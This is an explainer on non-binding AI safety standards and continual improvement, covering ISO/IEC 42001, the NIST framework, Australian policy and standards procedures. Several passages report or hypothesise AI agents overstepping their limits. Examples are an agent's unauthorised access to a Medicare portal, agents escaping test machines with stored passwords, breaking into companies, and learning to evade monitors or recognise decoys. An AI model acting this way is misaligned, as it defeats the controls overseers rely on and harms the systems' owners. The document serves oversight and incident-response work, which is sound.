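# Non-binding standards and continuous improvement in AI safety

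## What a non-binding standard is and how it differs from law

A non-binding standard is a published document that sets out how people should build, test or manage something, but that no law requires them to follow. Engineers have used such documents for well over a century, first for things like screw threads and electrical fittings and later for internet protocols. In artificial intelligence (AI), standards cover matters such as how a company should assess a system's risks before release, how testers should measure its errors, and which records the company should keep. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, a law-review article in favour of governing AI mainly through private standards, Mueller and Yoo (2025) define standards as "commonly agreed-upon ways of doing something" and say companies adopt them mainly because of market forces, not state orders.

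Supporters expect standards to make AI safer through repetition. A company that follows a standard plans its safety work, carries it out, checks the results, corrects what went wrong, and then starts again. This cycle is usually called continual improvement. Meanwhile, the body that published the standard revises it as people learn more. Because no one can force a company to start or continue the cycle, much of the debate is about what keeps companies following it and how the results compare with those of legislation.

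### Soft law and binding law

Binding law means statutes and regulations that a court or public authority can enforce with penalties or orders. Lawyers who write about technology often call it "hard law", and use "soft law" for instruments that set expectations but cannot be enforced in this way. Marchant (2019), in *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, counts private standards, professional guidelines, codes of conduct, principles and certification programmes as soft law because governments cannot enforce them directly.

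These instruments differ mostly in how precise they are and who writes them. A standard, in the strict sense, contains requirements specific enough to check. A guideline offers recommendations and leaves more to the reader's judgement. A code of conduct describes how the members of a profession, or the companies that sign it, should behave. A safety framework is a policy that a single company writes and can change on its own. In it, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them.

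Mueller and Yoo distinguish standards from the many lists of AI principles (such as accountability, transparency and fairness) that companies and governments have issued over the past decade. These lists give developers little help with day-to-day decisions, and outsiders can hardly show that anyone has broken them.

### One requirement in three forms

Take the requirement that a developer report serious incidents. The wordings in this table are invented, but typical of their kind.

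| Form | Wording | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | "A developer must notify the regulator of a serious incident within 72 hours of discovering it. Maximum penalty: $1 million." | The regulator and the courts, against every developer within the statute's scope |
| Standard | "The organisation shall establish a procedure for reporting serious incidents and shall keep a record of each report." | No public authority. An auditor can withhold a certificate, and a customer can sue if the contract requires the standard |
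| Company pledge | "We will promptly inform governments of serious incidents involving our models." | In the first place, only the company. Outsiders can criticise it |

Standards bodies use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but the "shall" in the middle row applies only to organisations that claim to follow the standard. The right-hand column leaves out some indirect pressure. Marchant points to insurers that could make risk management a condition of cover, and to government agencies that police unfair or deceptive business practices. Such an agency might act against a company that advertised a pledge and then broke it.

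California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The Attorney General can seek civil penalties from large developers that fail to report.

Australia had no such rule in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision) gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance programme, while researching medical spending. OpenAI said it learned of the breach only in August and that its review found no evidence that patient records were accessed, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). The company told the government in September by e-mailing a generic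 inbox that staff check once a day, AFP reported in The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). In October, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notification was at their discretion, and both said they would welcome a law requiring it.

A law with a reporting deadline that runs from discovery, as California's does, could have shortened only the part of the delay between August and September. The weeks of delay before OpenAI noticed anything came from a failure of monitoring, which a reporting duty alone would not have fixed.

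### Technical, testing and management-system standards

A technical standard describes the product itself, including its interfaces, data formats, and how it should behave in a given situation. One example in AI is P7009, a project of the engineering society IEEE on the fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems.

A testing standard describes how to measure a product. ISO/IEC TS 4213, for example, describes how to assess the performance of machine-learning classifiers, which are systems that sort inputs into categories. Readers can compare results from laboratories that follow it, but it does not set a minimum level of performance. Mueller and Yoo classify test procedures as technical standards, but it is useful to treat them separately in AI safety because people can agree on how to measure a danger long before they agree on how much of it to tolerate.

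A management-system standard describes how an organisation plans, runs, checks and corrects its work. The best-known AI example is ISO/IEC 42001. These standards do not require a particular level of product safety, so a company could in principle be certified and still release a model that many outsiders consider dangerous, provided it had followed the standard's procedure for assessing and accepting the risk.

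### Who writes AI standards, and what consensus means

Most standards come from standards bodies, which draft and publish them by an agreed procedure. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work through national standards bodies and handle AI in a joint subcommittee. A joint committee of the European bodies CEN and CENELEC is drafting standards to support the European Union's AI Act. ETSI, which began in telecommunications, works on the security of AI systems. IEEE started an initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems in 2016. Marchant reports that by early 2019 IEEE had approved fourteen standards projects, on subjects from algorithmic bias to automated facial analysis.

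Governments and industry groups write such documents too. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, publishes voluntary guidance, including the AI Risk Management Framework. Large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI, which aims, among other things, to share best practices. Civil-society groups such as Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch joined later. A single firm can also set a standard without meaning to write one. Mueller and Yoo give the example of CUDA, Nvidia's platform for computing on its chips, which became so common in AI training that developers treated it as the industry standard.

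ISO/IEC Guide 2, the vocabulary that ISO and IEC share, defines a standard more narrowly. A document qualifies only if the parties established it by consensus and a recognised body approved it. Consensus means general agreement, not necessarily unanimity, without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. The process must also try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments.

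The words "sustained", "substantial" and "important" largely determine when an objection can block a clause. Suppose a committee is drafting a clause on testing models before release and one developer objects. The committee has to hear the objection and try to resolve it. If the developer drops the objection, or if the point is minor, the clause goes ahead. If several large developers keep objecting on a substantial point, the committee will probably soften the clause or drop it. Consensus therefore gives a text broad support among those who took part, but also gives the companies that would follow it considerable power over how strict it is.

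### Three meanings of "open"

Standards bodies often describe their work as open. This can mean that anyone may help draft a standard, read it for free, or propose changes to it, but few bodies allow all three.

| Body | Who takes part in drafting | Cost of reading | Who can propose changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | Experts appointed by national bodies | Many texts are for sale only | The public, through national bodies |
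| CEN and CENELEC | Experts appointed by national bodies | National bodies sell the texts | The public, through national bodies |
| IEEE | Individuals who join a working group | Mostly for sale, with some AI ethics standards free | Participants, and the public during review periods |
| ETSI | Member organisations, which pay a fee | Free | Mainly members |
| NIST | Agency staff, with outsiders at workshops | Free | Anyone, when NIST invites comments |
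| Internet Engineering Task Force | Anyone | Free | Anyone |

The last of these, which maintains the core protocols of the internet, comes closest to being open in every sense, though AI is not its main focus. Mueller and Yoo describe it as having no formal membership and working through mailing lists and three meetings a year, all open to anyone. But taking part still takes time, which is harder for a volunteer to find than for an engineer whose company pays for it.

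The price of ISO standards matters for safety because a journalist or researcher who wants to check a company's claim to follow one usually has to buy the text first.

### The pacing problem

The usual case for relying on soft law in AI starts from the pacing problem, the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the rules that govern it. In 2019, Marchant gave several reasons to expect a wide gap in AI. The technology cuts across industries and the remits of government agencies. No existing agency was responsible for some of the concerns about it, such as unemployment or the risks of a future superintelligence. Its course was uncertain, and competing governments hesitated to slow their own companies. An organisation that publishes a standard or code can revise it without the formal rulemaking required of a government agency, and can apply it across borders.

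He returned to the argument in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), using nanotechnology as his example. About fifteen years earlier, he had sat in discussions where people insisted that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, yet in 2021 the United States still had no law specific to the field. This is good evidence that legislatures can be slow, but weaker evidence for soft law, because the lack of a statute doesn't show how well voluntary programmes worked in its place.

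Marchant also predicted in 2019 that comprehensive regulation of AI would not come for some time, except perhaps after a disaster. The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024 without a disaster prompting it. The gap he described lasted about five years in the EU, which is long for AI but much shorter than the one for nanotechnology.

### From principles to auditable standards

Soft law filled the gap quickly. A team at Arizona State University, where Marchant teaches law, searched for every AI soft-law programme published up to the end of 2019 and found 634, the earliest from 2001. *Soft law 2.0*, the project's account of the work, dates only 20 of them to before 2015. The public sector was responsible for 36% of the programmes, according to Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, by Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Marchant, so the phrase "self-regulation" understates the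 role of governments. Private companies acting alone started about 23% of the programmes in the United States, but only about 1% in Europe.

*Soft law 2.0* classes only 60 of the 634 as standards, a little under a tenth. It counts 344 as recommendations or strategies, 158 as sets of principles and 16 as certification or voluntary programmes.

Gutierrez and Marchant found that about 30% of programmes publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcing or implementing their contents. Marchant gives a similar figure in a Carnegie Council essay, where he puts the share without one at about two-thirds. Some mechanisms were internal, such as staff training, internal procedures, a budget or a responsible committee. Others relied on outsiders, for example through third-party verification or pressure on suppliers. Gutierrez and Marchant classified the programmes' texts and did not measure conduct. A programme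 that described a committee therefore counts towards the 30% even if the committee never met, and some of the remaining 70% may have had unpublished arrangements. The database also ends before frontier developers began to publish safety frameworks, so its percentages do not cover those frameworks.

Since 2023, more of the effort has gone into auditable standards, which contain requirements that an outsider can check a company against. That year the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act, and in December ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, which certification bodies can use to audit companies. Principles are still in use, but an audit report is more useful than a statement of values to a customer or regulator who wants evidence.

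### Australia's voluntary standard and what replaced it

Australia went from a voluntary standard to plans for binding law in about two years. In September 2024 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the *Voluntary AI Safety Standard*, a set of ten "guardrails" for organisations that develop or use AI. These included risk management, testing and monitoring, human control, and a process for affected people to challenge an AI system's decisions. Under the ninth, organisations were to keep records so that third parties could assess their compliance. The department said in *The legal landscape for AI in Australia* that the standard was not intended to create new legal obligations.

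The department also told businesses that complying with the standard would ensure they complied with "international laws", because its language matched international standards. This confuses standards with law. A company that follows an ISO standard still has to find out what the law requires in each country where it sells.

At the same time, the government consulted on mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses. According to the law firm White & Case's *Australia launches new AI guidance*, these were identical to the voluntary ones except for the tenth. The tenth voluntary guardrail was to engage with stakeholders, whereas the mandatory version would have required a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that an organisation met the requirements.

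Thirteen months later, on 21 October 2025, the department issued its *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025), which cut the ten guardrails to six practices. The department says the new guidance "evolves" the standard, while White & Case call it a replacement and found it somewhat surprising so soon after the original. Record-keeping for third parties and the process for challenging decisions no longer have their own headings. The content is not necessarily weaker, since the guidance comes in a short version and a longer one with detailed sub-provisions, and White & Case judge it more prescriptive than the 2024 text. The department confirmed that the longer version builds on the principles of the 2024 standard, so White & Case conclude that companies can keep relying on policies they built around the old guardrails.

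The National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws to deal with AI risks instead of creating the mandatory guardrails, according to IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*. In July 2026, however, Prime Minister Albanese and his colleagues Ayres and Charlton announced "Australian Standards for AI", which they expected to legislate early the next year. Their announcement, *AI in Australia's interests*, dealt mostly with data centres and copyright. It used "standard" to mean binding law, whereas the 2024 title had used the word for something non-binding.

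The Medicare breach became public in September, after that announcement, so it cannot explain the decision to legislate, but it did influence what the legislation would contain. On 10 November 2026 the government announced that the legislation would include safety and security duties for frontier developers, enforced by a regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to notify the government of incidents "rapidly".

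No draft bill accompanied the announcement, and the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists the open questions: which companies the duties will cover, what counts as an incident, and what "rapidly" means. One proposed duty is to respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes. If the final law includes it, frontier developers that want to operate in Australia will be legally required to keep up with revisions, which they were free to ignore under the 2024 standard.

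## How a standard is meant to improve practice inside a company

A standard makes AI safer only if a company's staff change what they do, whether the company adopted it by choice or because a law required it. Management-system standards are meant to bring about such changes through the plan-do-check-act cycle. Staff repeatedly plan a change, carry it out, check whether it had the intended effect, and act on the result by keeping, altering or dropping the change.

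The cycle comes from manufacturing. The physicist Walter Shewhart worked out an early version for quality control in the 1930s, and the statistician W. Edwards Deming taught it in Japan after the Second World War. A factory machine may cut hundreds of bolts a day, so an engineer who adjusts it to correct their length knows by evening whether the adjustment worked. AI developers rarely get safety results so quickly or in such numbers, which causes much of the difficulty in applying the cycle to AI safety.

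### The cycle in ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 applies this routine to AI. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #12* (2024), a law firm overview, describes it as a voluntary standard for "establishing, implementing, maintaining and continually improving" an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. The standard's first three clauses cover preliminaries such as definitions, and the other seven set out the requirements in the order of the cycle.

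| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Scope (plan) | The company's activities, its legal duties, and what customers, regulators and others expect of it | A written statement of which activities and AI systems the management system covers |
| Leadership (plan) | The scope and the company's strategy | An AI policy from top management, and named people responsible for carrying it out |
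| Risk assessment (plan) | The company's own criteria for acceptable risk, and information about each system and the people it could affect | A ranked list of risks, and an assessment of the consequences for individuals and society |
| Controls (plan and do) | The ranked risks, and a list of reference controls in an annex to the standard | A plan for treating the risks, a statement of which controls the company uses and why it leaves others out, and the working controls |
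| Monitoring (check) | Measurements, logs and test results | Evidence of whether the controls work and the company is meeting its objectives |
| Internal audit (check) | The standard, the company's own rules, and its records | A report of where practice departs from either |
| Management review (check) | Audit reports, monitoring results, earlier decisions, and changes outside the company | Decisions about what to improve |
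| Corrective action (act) | A nonconformity, which means a failure to meet a requirement | A finding about the cause, a fix, and a later check that the fix worked |

The company makes the most important choices at the beginning, including which parts of its work the standard will cover. A developer that sells an agent that writes and runs software for clients could limit the scope to that product and leave out the laboratory where it trains and tests unreleased models. An outside body could then certify the company accurately, but a reader would learn nothing about the laboratory from the certificate.

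The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The annex lists controls for areas such as data quality, record-keeping and informing users, but a company may leave out a control if it gives a reason. Managers designated by the company approve the plan and accept the remaining risk. The standard does require the company to assess consequences for people outside the company, which a purely commercial risk assessment might omit. According to Freshfields, it also requires people whose work affects the organisation's AI performance to have the necessary skills.

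The last row of the table contains the part of the standard most likely to change practice. Suppose an internal auditor finds that the agent could open a client's payroll folder, which it didn't need to see and company rules put off limits. Someone removes the agent's access that afternoon. This fixes the immediate problem, but the standard requires more. The company has to consider why the agent had access, and may discover that a set-up script gives every new agent the same broad permissions. It then changes the script, looks for other agents with permissions they don't need, and checks later whether the problem has recurred. If necessary, it also changes the management system, for example by adding permissions to the checks before release.

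However, a dangerous event can happen without a nonconformity. If the agent had deleted a client's files while everyone followed the rules and every control worked as designed, an auditor might have no failed requirement to report. A careful company can close this gap with its own rule requiring a search for the cause of every harmful or nearly harmful event.

### The four functions of the NIST framework

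The other text that companies commonly use for this purpose is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). It divides the work into four functions:

- Govern covers policies, responsibilities and the general culture around risk, and applies at every stage.
- Map means finding out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
- Measure means assessing the risks and tracking them over time.
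- Manage means deciding which risks to deal with first, and then dealing with them.

For the software agent, mapping would mean listing the client systems it can reach. Measuring would mean finding out how often it strays outside its task, and managing would mean deciding whether to restrict its permissions before or after the next release.

Most of NIST's framework has a counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001. Govern corresponds roughly to scope and leadership, map and measure to risk assessment and monitoring, and manage to controls and corrective action. The main difference is that a company that claims to follow ISO/IEC 42001 has to carry out all the steps, including the internal audit and the management review, while NIST intended organisations to apply its framework "in varying degrees and capacities". A company could therefore map its risks thoroughly, do little about them, and still truthfully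 say that it uses NIST's framework.

NIST and others have since added more specific guidance. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists a 2024 profile for generative AI and an April 2026 concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. According to Mondaq's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, a partnership led by the US Treasury finished a version for the financial industry in February 2026 that keeps the four functions but puts 230 controls under them. It is also voluntary. One control is to develop a policy on acceptable uses of AI, and another is to examine a system's privacy risks and document the results.

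The core text is being revised to reflect the administration's priorities, not what companies learned from using the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In February 2026, the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations urged the Commerce Department to keep the framework's core structure and functions. They pointed out that companies had "invested heavily in implementing it", as ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026) reports. In August 2026, NIST's website still listed the revised version as in progress.

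### The October 2026 practices for incidents in training and testing

Both texts cover AI in general. On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance on the much narrower problem of agents that break out of the limits their developers set during training and testing. This problem had become urgent over the summer. The guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (2026), applies to agents that exist now. ExecutiveGov reported that an executive order had told agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, which is why the title uses that term.

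The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator has imposed to limit the task or ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take the action. According to National Law Review's summary of the document, an "SI control near-miss" is an event that stopped short of an incident, although the danger of one was imminent or reasonably foreseeable.

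For example, an agent fixing a bug on an isolated test machine might find a stored password and use it to try to reach an outside server. This is a control incident if the agent succeeds, and probably a near-miss if a firewall stops it. But if the agent tried this because an attacker had planted an instruction in a file it was reading (prompt injection), the event is neither, although it may be an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

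The chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security company, criticized this exclusion in a TechRadar opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* Separating the cases makes sense because an agent that a stranger misled needs a different fix from one that went astray by itself. But a company that counted only control incidents would underestimate how often its agents do harmful things.

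The guidance also leaves out much of what people usually mean by an AI incident. At a NIST workshop in May, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, proposed two broad categories: attacks on AI systems, and harm from their misuse or malfunction. Control incidents fit in the second category, but so do cases the October practices do not cover, such as criminals using a model to help make a weapon or a chatbot encouraging a user's delusions.

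The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. CISA mentioned in particular unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. There are ten, in five stages:

| Stage | Practices | Some of the measures they include |
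|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls. 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff | Give agents only the access their task needs. Hold drills. Assess the risk before a run starts |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity. 4. Testing and securing the monitors | Plant decoys that reveal an agent outside its bounds. Keep agents away from the logs |
| Respond | 5. Collecting and analysing evidence. 6. Shutting down undesired activity | Save the model and its records. Pause similar agents and revoke passwords |
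| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before resuming | Rebuild from versions known to be clean. Replay the incident against the new controls |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties. 9. Notifying government. 10. Informing the public | Warn everyone whose systems the agent compromised. Share lessons with other companies |

Most of this cycle is familiar from ISO/IEC 42001, but the October practices are more concrete. Under them, developers should design controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. The practices also warn that the fix for an incident during training should neither reinforce the behaviour that led to it nor make later misbehaviour harder to detect, a concern with no equivalent in a factory. For example, if a developer penalises a model every time a monitor raises an alarm, the model could learn to stay within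 its limits, or it could learn to repeat the behaviour without setting off the alarm.

The agencies tell companies to meet their existing legal reporting duties first, such as reporting cybersecurity incidents to CISA, and then to voluntarily share control incidents and near-misses with NIST's AI centre, CAISSI, and with the NSA. These reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which systems it broke into. Companies should also notify organisations whose systems the agent passed through to reach its target and, where appropriate, tell the public as early as feasible.

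The company still decides whether to start or resume a run. Its leaders should go ahead only if they are satisfied with the level of risk, but the agencies do not say what that level should be.

### Six near-misses, then one

Reports of near-misses are useful only if a company can use them to tell whether its fixes work, which is harder than it looks. Suppose a developer runs an agent 300 times on isolated machines and records 6 near-misses, all attempts by the agent to reach the internet with a stored password. Staff find that a set-up script leaves the password in a file, and they change the script. In the next 300 runs they record 1 near-miss. The rate seems to have fallen from 2% to 0.33%, and managers reviewing the result would probably call the corrective action effective.

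But luck could also explain the difference. If the change did nothing, each of the 7 near-misses was as likely to fall in the second batch as in the first, like a coin flip. Seven flips have 2⁷ = 128 possible outcomes. The second batch gets no near-misses in one of these outcomes and exactly one in seven of them. So by luck alone, the second batch would get 1 or fewer near-misses in 8 of 128 outcomes, or about 6% of the time.

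This is encouraging, but it does not establish an improvement, and 6% probably understates the role of luck. The developer looked for a cause because the first batch was bad, and the batch after an unusually bad one tends to be better anyway. If the true average were 3.5 near-misses per 300 runs throughout, about one batch in seven would contain 6 or more, and the next batch would contain fewer than 6 about 86% of the time. A team that changes something after every bad batch will usually see the numbers improve, even if the changes have no effect.

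The developer can get better evidence by running the old and new set-ups side by side and for longer. If it ran each 600 times and the proportions held, it would record 12 near-misses with the old script and 2 with the new one. If both scripts really had the same near-miss rate, a split at least that favourable to the new one would occur about 0.6% of the time.

What if the second batch had been completely clean? Zero near-misses in 300 runs doesn't mean that the rate is zero. If each run has a probability *p* of a near-miss, and the runs are independent, the probability of getting through *n* runs without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this probability drops to 5%:

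(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. For 300 runs with no near-misses, the limit is about 1%, meaning that if the true rate were 1% or higher, the developer would have had at most a 5% chance of seeing none. The developer recorded one near-miss, so the limit is about 1.6%, not far below the initial 2%.

The limit falls slowly, and a developer would need 300,000 clean runs to get it down to one in 100,000. The runs would also have to be independent, and test runs often are not. If the 300 runs consisted of 30 tasks repeated ten times each, and the agent behaved the same way on every repeat, the developer would have only 30 observations and a limit of about 10%. The limit also applies only to the conditions tested, and clients may give the agent tasks that nobody thought to include.

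A company can also get evidence that doesn't depend on counting. It could replay the six failed attempts against the new script, much as the October practices recommend for incidents, to test directly whether the script removes the password. Success would be good evidence that one route is closed but little evidence about others, and an agent that cannot find a password may look for another way out.

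Even a real fall in recorded near-misses can have a bad explanation, such as a broken monitor, staff who have grown tired of filling in forms, or an agent that has learned to avoid detection. A company that has just improved its monitoring should expect the count to rise, so managers who treat every rise as a failure give their staff a reason to look less carefully for near-misses.

### Where the cycle breaks down

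A company that does all of this conscientiously may still not become safer. ISO/IEC 42001 requires it to continually improve the "suitability, adequacy and effectiveness" of its AI management system. Effectiveness here means achieving planned results, which the company sets itself. Improving the system would show up as improved safety only if the risks stayed constant. The company could honestly report better training, faster audits and fewer overdue corrective actions in a year when its models became more dangerous because it had made them much more capable.

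A company can also end up focusing on records rather than results. An auditor can establish in an afternoon whether a risk assessment exists and whether the right person signed it, but may need weeks and specialist knowledge to judge whether it is correct. A company preparing for an audit will put effort where the auditor will look. It is more likely to favor records when a control requires it to have a policy, like the one on acceptable uses in the financial framework, than when a control requires the system to pass a test. Records are still useful, since without logs the staff in the example could never have traced the near-misses to a script.

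The problem is most serious for rare, catastrophic failures. If a failure happens on average once in 100,000 runs, a developer that tests an agent 300 times has about a 0.3% chance of seeing it. If clients then run the agent a million times in the first month, they should expect around ten such failures. The check step would eventually reveal the failure, but only after the harm had happened, and if the harm were large enough there might be no opportunity to act on the information.

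Feedback can also arrive late for more ordinary reasons. According to the TechRadar piece, one developer took 72 days to detect an unauthorised message from a model to an outside organisation, and another took about four months to confirm that its agent had broken into several companies. Many companies keep logs for only 90 days, so the evidence can be gone before anyone looks for it. Even with the logs, investigators may not find the cause. Participants in the May workshop said that AI incidents are difficult to reproduce because a system can behave differently when it is run again under similar conditions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. In its report on the workshop, NIST warns that incident-response cycles designed for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI, as quoted in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI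 Incident-Response Road Map*.

Defenders of the cycle reasonably argue that a company can learn from near-misses without waiting for its own catastrophe. Near-misses are far more common than disasters and often begin in the same way. For example, when an agent tries a stored password and a firewall blocks it, the company can see most of what would have gone wrong without the firewall.

Companies can also learn from each other's incidents by checking whether their own controls would have prevented them. The TechRadar article counts roughly 30 cases, disclosed by four frontier developers between July and October 2026, of agents taking unauthorised actions in training or testing, and estimates that the real number is above 80. Developers can also pool their test results. If ten developers each have 300 clean runs, together they have 3,000, which lowers the upper limit on the failure rate from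 1% to 0.1%, provided that their agents and controls are similar enough to count together.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, runs channels for this kind of exchange. Its slides for the May workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish continuous sharing, meant to help everyone learn, from formal reports to an authority, meant for oversight. The Forum warns against reporting deadlines too short for thorough analysis, and against assuming that a duty to report can substitute for the ability to respond. Both warnings are reasonable, but they also suit companies that don't want tight deadlines.

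The value of the reply depends on whether companies share what they find, and they have reasons not to. An article in National Law Review predicts that the new definitions of incident and near-miss will shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and the documents that opponents can demand in lawsuits. It advises companies to have counsel direct investigations where appropriate, so that the findings stay legally privileged. This is sensible advice for any single company, but if every company follows it, the explanations of why agents misbehaved, which the agencies particularly want to collect, will be the findings least likely to be shared.

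Near-misses are also better evidence about some dangers than others. An agent that escapes from a test environment usually has to get past several barriers, and each failed attempt can leave a trace. When a model helps someone plan a biological attack, the conversations could look like ordinary questions about chemistry, and the developer might have no near-miss to record before the attack itself.

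## How standards are written and revised, and how fast

Supporters of standards often claim that standards keep up with AI better than law does. Mueller and Yoo argue that the people who write standards work close to the technology and can respond quickly when it changes. They concede that detailed specifications go out of date sooner than general ones, and that democratic accountability often reduces speed.

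How quickly a non-binding standard can be revised depends on who has to agree to it. An agency or company that needs nobody else's consent can revise a document within weeks, while a body that needs many countries to agree usually takes years. In 2026 the European Union amended its AI Act, a binding law, faster than ISO and IEC normally finish a standard.

### The ISO and IEC procedure

ISO/IEC (2026) set out their procedure in a rulebook, the ISO/IEC Directives, which since this year's edition has been the same for both organisations. A new standard goes through up to six steps:

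1. **Proposal.** A national standards body, or another party the rules entitle to do so, proposes the standard. The responsible committee votes for 12 weeks, or 8 if its chair shortens the period. Two-thirds of the members voting must approve, and at least four or five must promise experts.
2. **Working draft.** The experts write a text and revise it until they agree. This step has no fixed length.
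3. **Committee draft.** National bodies comment for 8 to 16 weeks. The chair can skip this step, or repeat it if members still disagree.
4. **Enquiry draft.** All national bodies vote for 12 weeks. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee members voting are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative.
5. **Final draft.** National bodies vote for six weeks on a text that can no longer change technically. The committee can skip this vote if the enquiry led to no technical changes.
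6. **Publication.** ISO and IEC publish the standard within six weeks.

After the proposal passes, the default comment and voting periods add up to 26 weeks (8 + 12 + 6), or about six months. The rest of the time goes mostly to drafting, translating and dealing with comments. ISO's planning chart for committees lists tracks of 18, 24 and 36 months. On the 36-month track, the committee has 23 months to prepare the enquiry draft, and the remaining stages take 13. Standard Norge's *Opplæringstrinn II*, a training course for Norwegian committee members, gives 9 months as the shortest possible path.

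ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the final vote after 36 months, though a committee can get one extension of up to a year. The limits used to be much looser. In 2003, ISO cut the maximum time to publication from seven years to five.

The committee has to review a published standard by its "stability date", the end of the period in which users can expect the text to stay the same. For a first edition, this is at most five years after publication. If the committee then confirms the text unchanged, it can set the next date up to 12 years ahead. ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023, so its first review is due by the end of 2028. The committee can start a revision sooner.

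Suppose a standard requires developers to plant decoys that reveal when an agent goes outside its bounds, and researchers then discover that new agents recognise the decoys. The committee has to amend or revise the standard, which means a new draft and another 12-week enquiry. It can't issue a correction or clarification instead, because corrections fix only accidental errors in the text, not outdated advice, and clarifications can't change the requirements. If the discovery comes during the final six-week vote on the original standard, the committee publishes the text as it is and files the comment about the decoys for the next review.

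ISO and IEC have a quicker option for urgent needs, the Publicly Available Specification. It requires only a simple majority in an eight-week vote, but it expires after six years at most unless the committee turns it into another kind of document.

### NIST guidance and the zero drafts

NIST drafts its own guidance, invites comments and decides what to change without an outside vote. For the AI Risk Management Framework, it asked the public for information in July 2021, published a concept paper that December and two drafts in 2022, and released the final version in January 2023, 18 months after it began. The agency promised a formal review by 2028, but the White House started the current revision before then. NIST can move much faster on a narrow subject, as it did with the October 2026 practices for incidents in training and testing.

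Through its "zero drafts" pilot, NIST is trying to give standards bodies a head start on subjects that need a formal standard. Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's AI standards group, describes the project as work done before standardisation begins (Dunietz, in *AI Standards Zero Drafts*). People had told the agency that AI standards needed to come quickly and to draw on expertise from a much wider range of people, which is hard to do at the same time. In the pilot, NIST asks the public which topics to choose, publishes a concept paper, writes a draft, revises it after comments, and then submits it to a standards body as a proposal.

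One of the pilot's two drafts sets out what developers should publish about their models and datasets, and the other will offer a general framework for testing and evaluating AI systems. NIST announced the project in March 2025, released the first full draft, on documentation, in July 2026, and took comments until 16 September. NIST will go through further rounds before submitting the text, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026).

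NIST took 16 months to produce a first public draft, which is not yet a standard. If it submits the text to ISO and IEC in January 2027, the committee approves the proposal by April, and the work then takes 18 to 36 months, the standard will appear between late 2028 and spring 2030. Most of a long project is spent writing, and a thorough draft could save the committee much of that time. It can't shorten the votes, and the committee is free to reopen anything in it. Wider participation may be the better argument for the pilot, since people who would never join a standards committee can e-mail NIST.

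### Internet documents and living standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) lets anyone post a draft, which expires after six months unless the author updates it. If a working group adopts the draft, its members revise it by mailing list until the chairs judge that they have "rough consensus". The whole organisation then gets at least two weeks to comment, a steering group reviews the text, and the IETF publishes it under a permanent number. The text under that number never changes, so any revision has to be a new document that goes through the same procedure.

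An IETF standard can take as long to write as an ISO one. The IETF working group on TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, published its first draft of version 1.3 in April 2014 and finished in August 2018, after 28 drafts. The previous version was ten years old by then. Part of the delay was useful. Browser makers tested the drafts and found that some network equipment blocked the new connections, so the group changed the design before publishing it.

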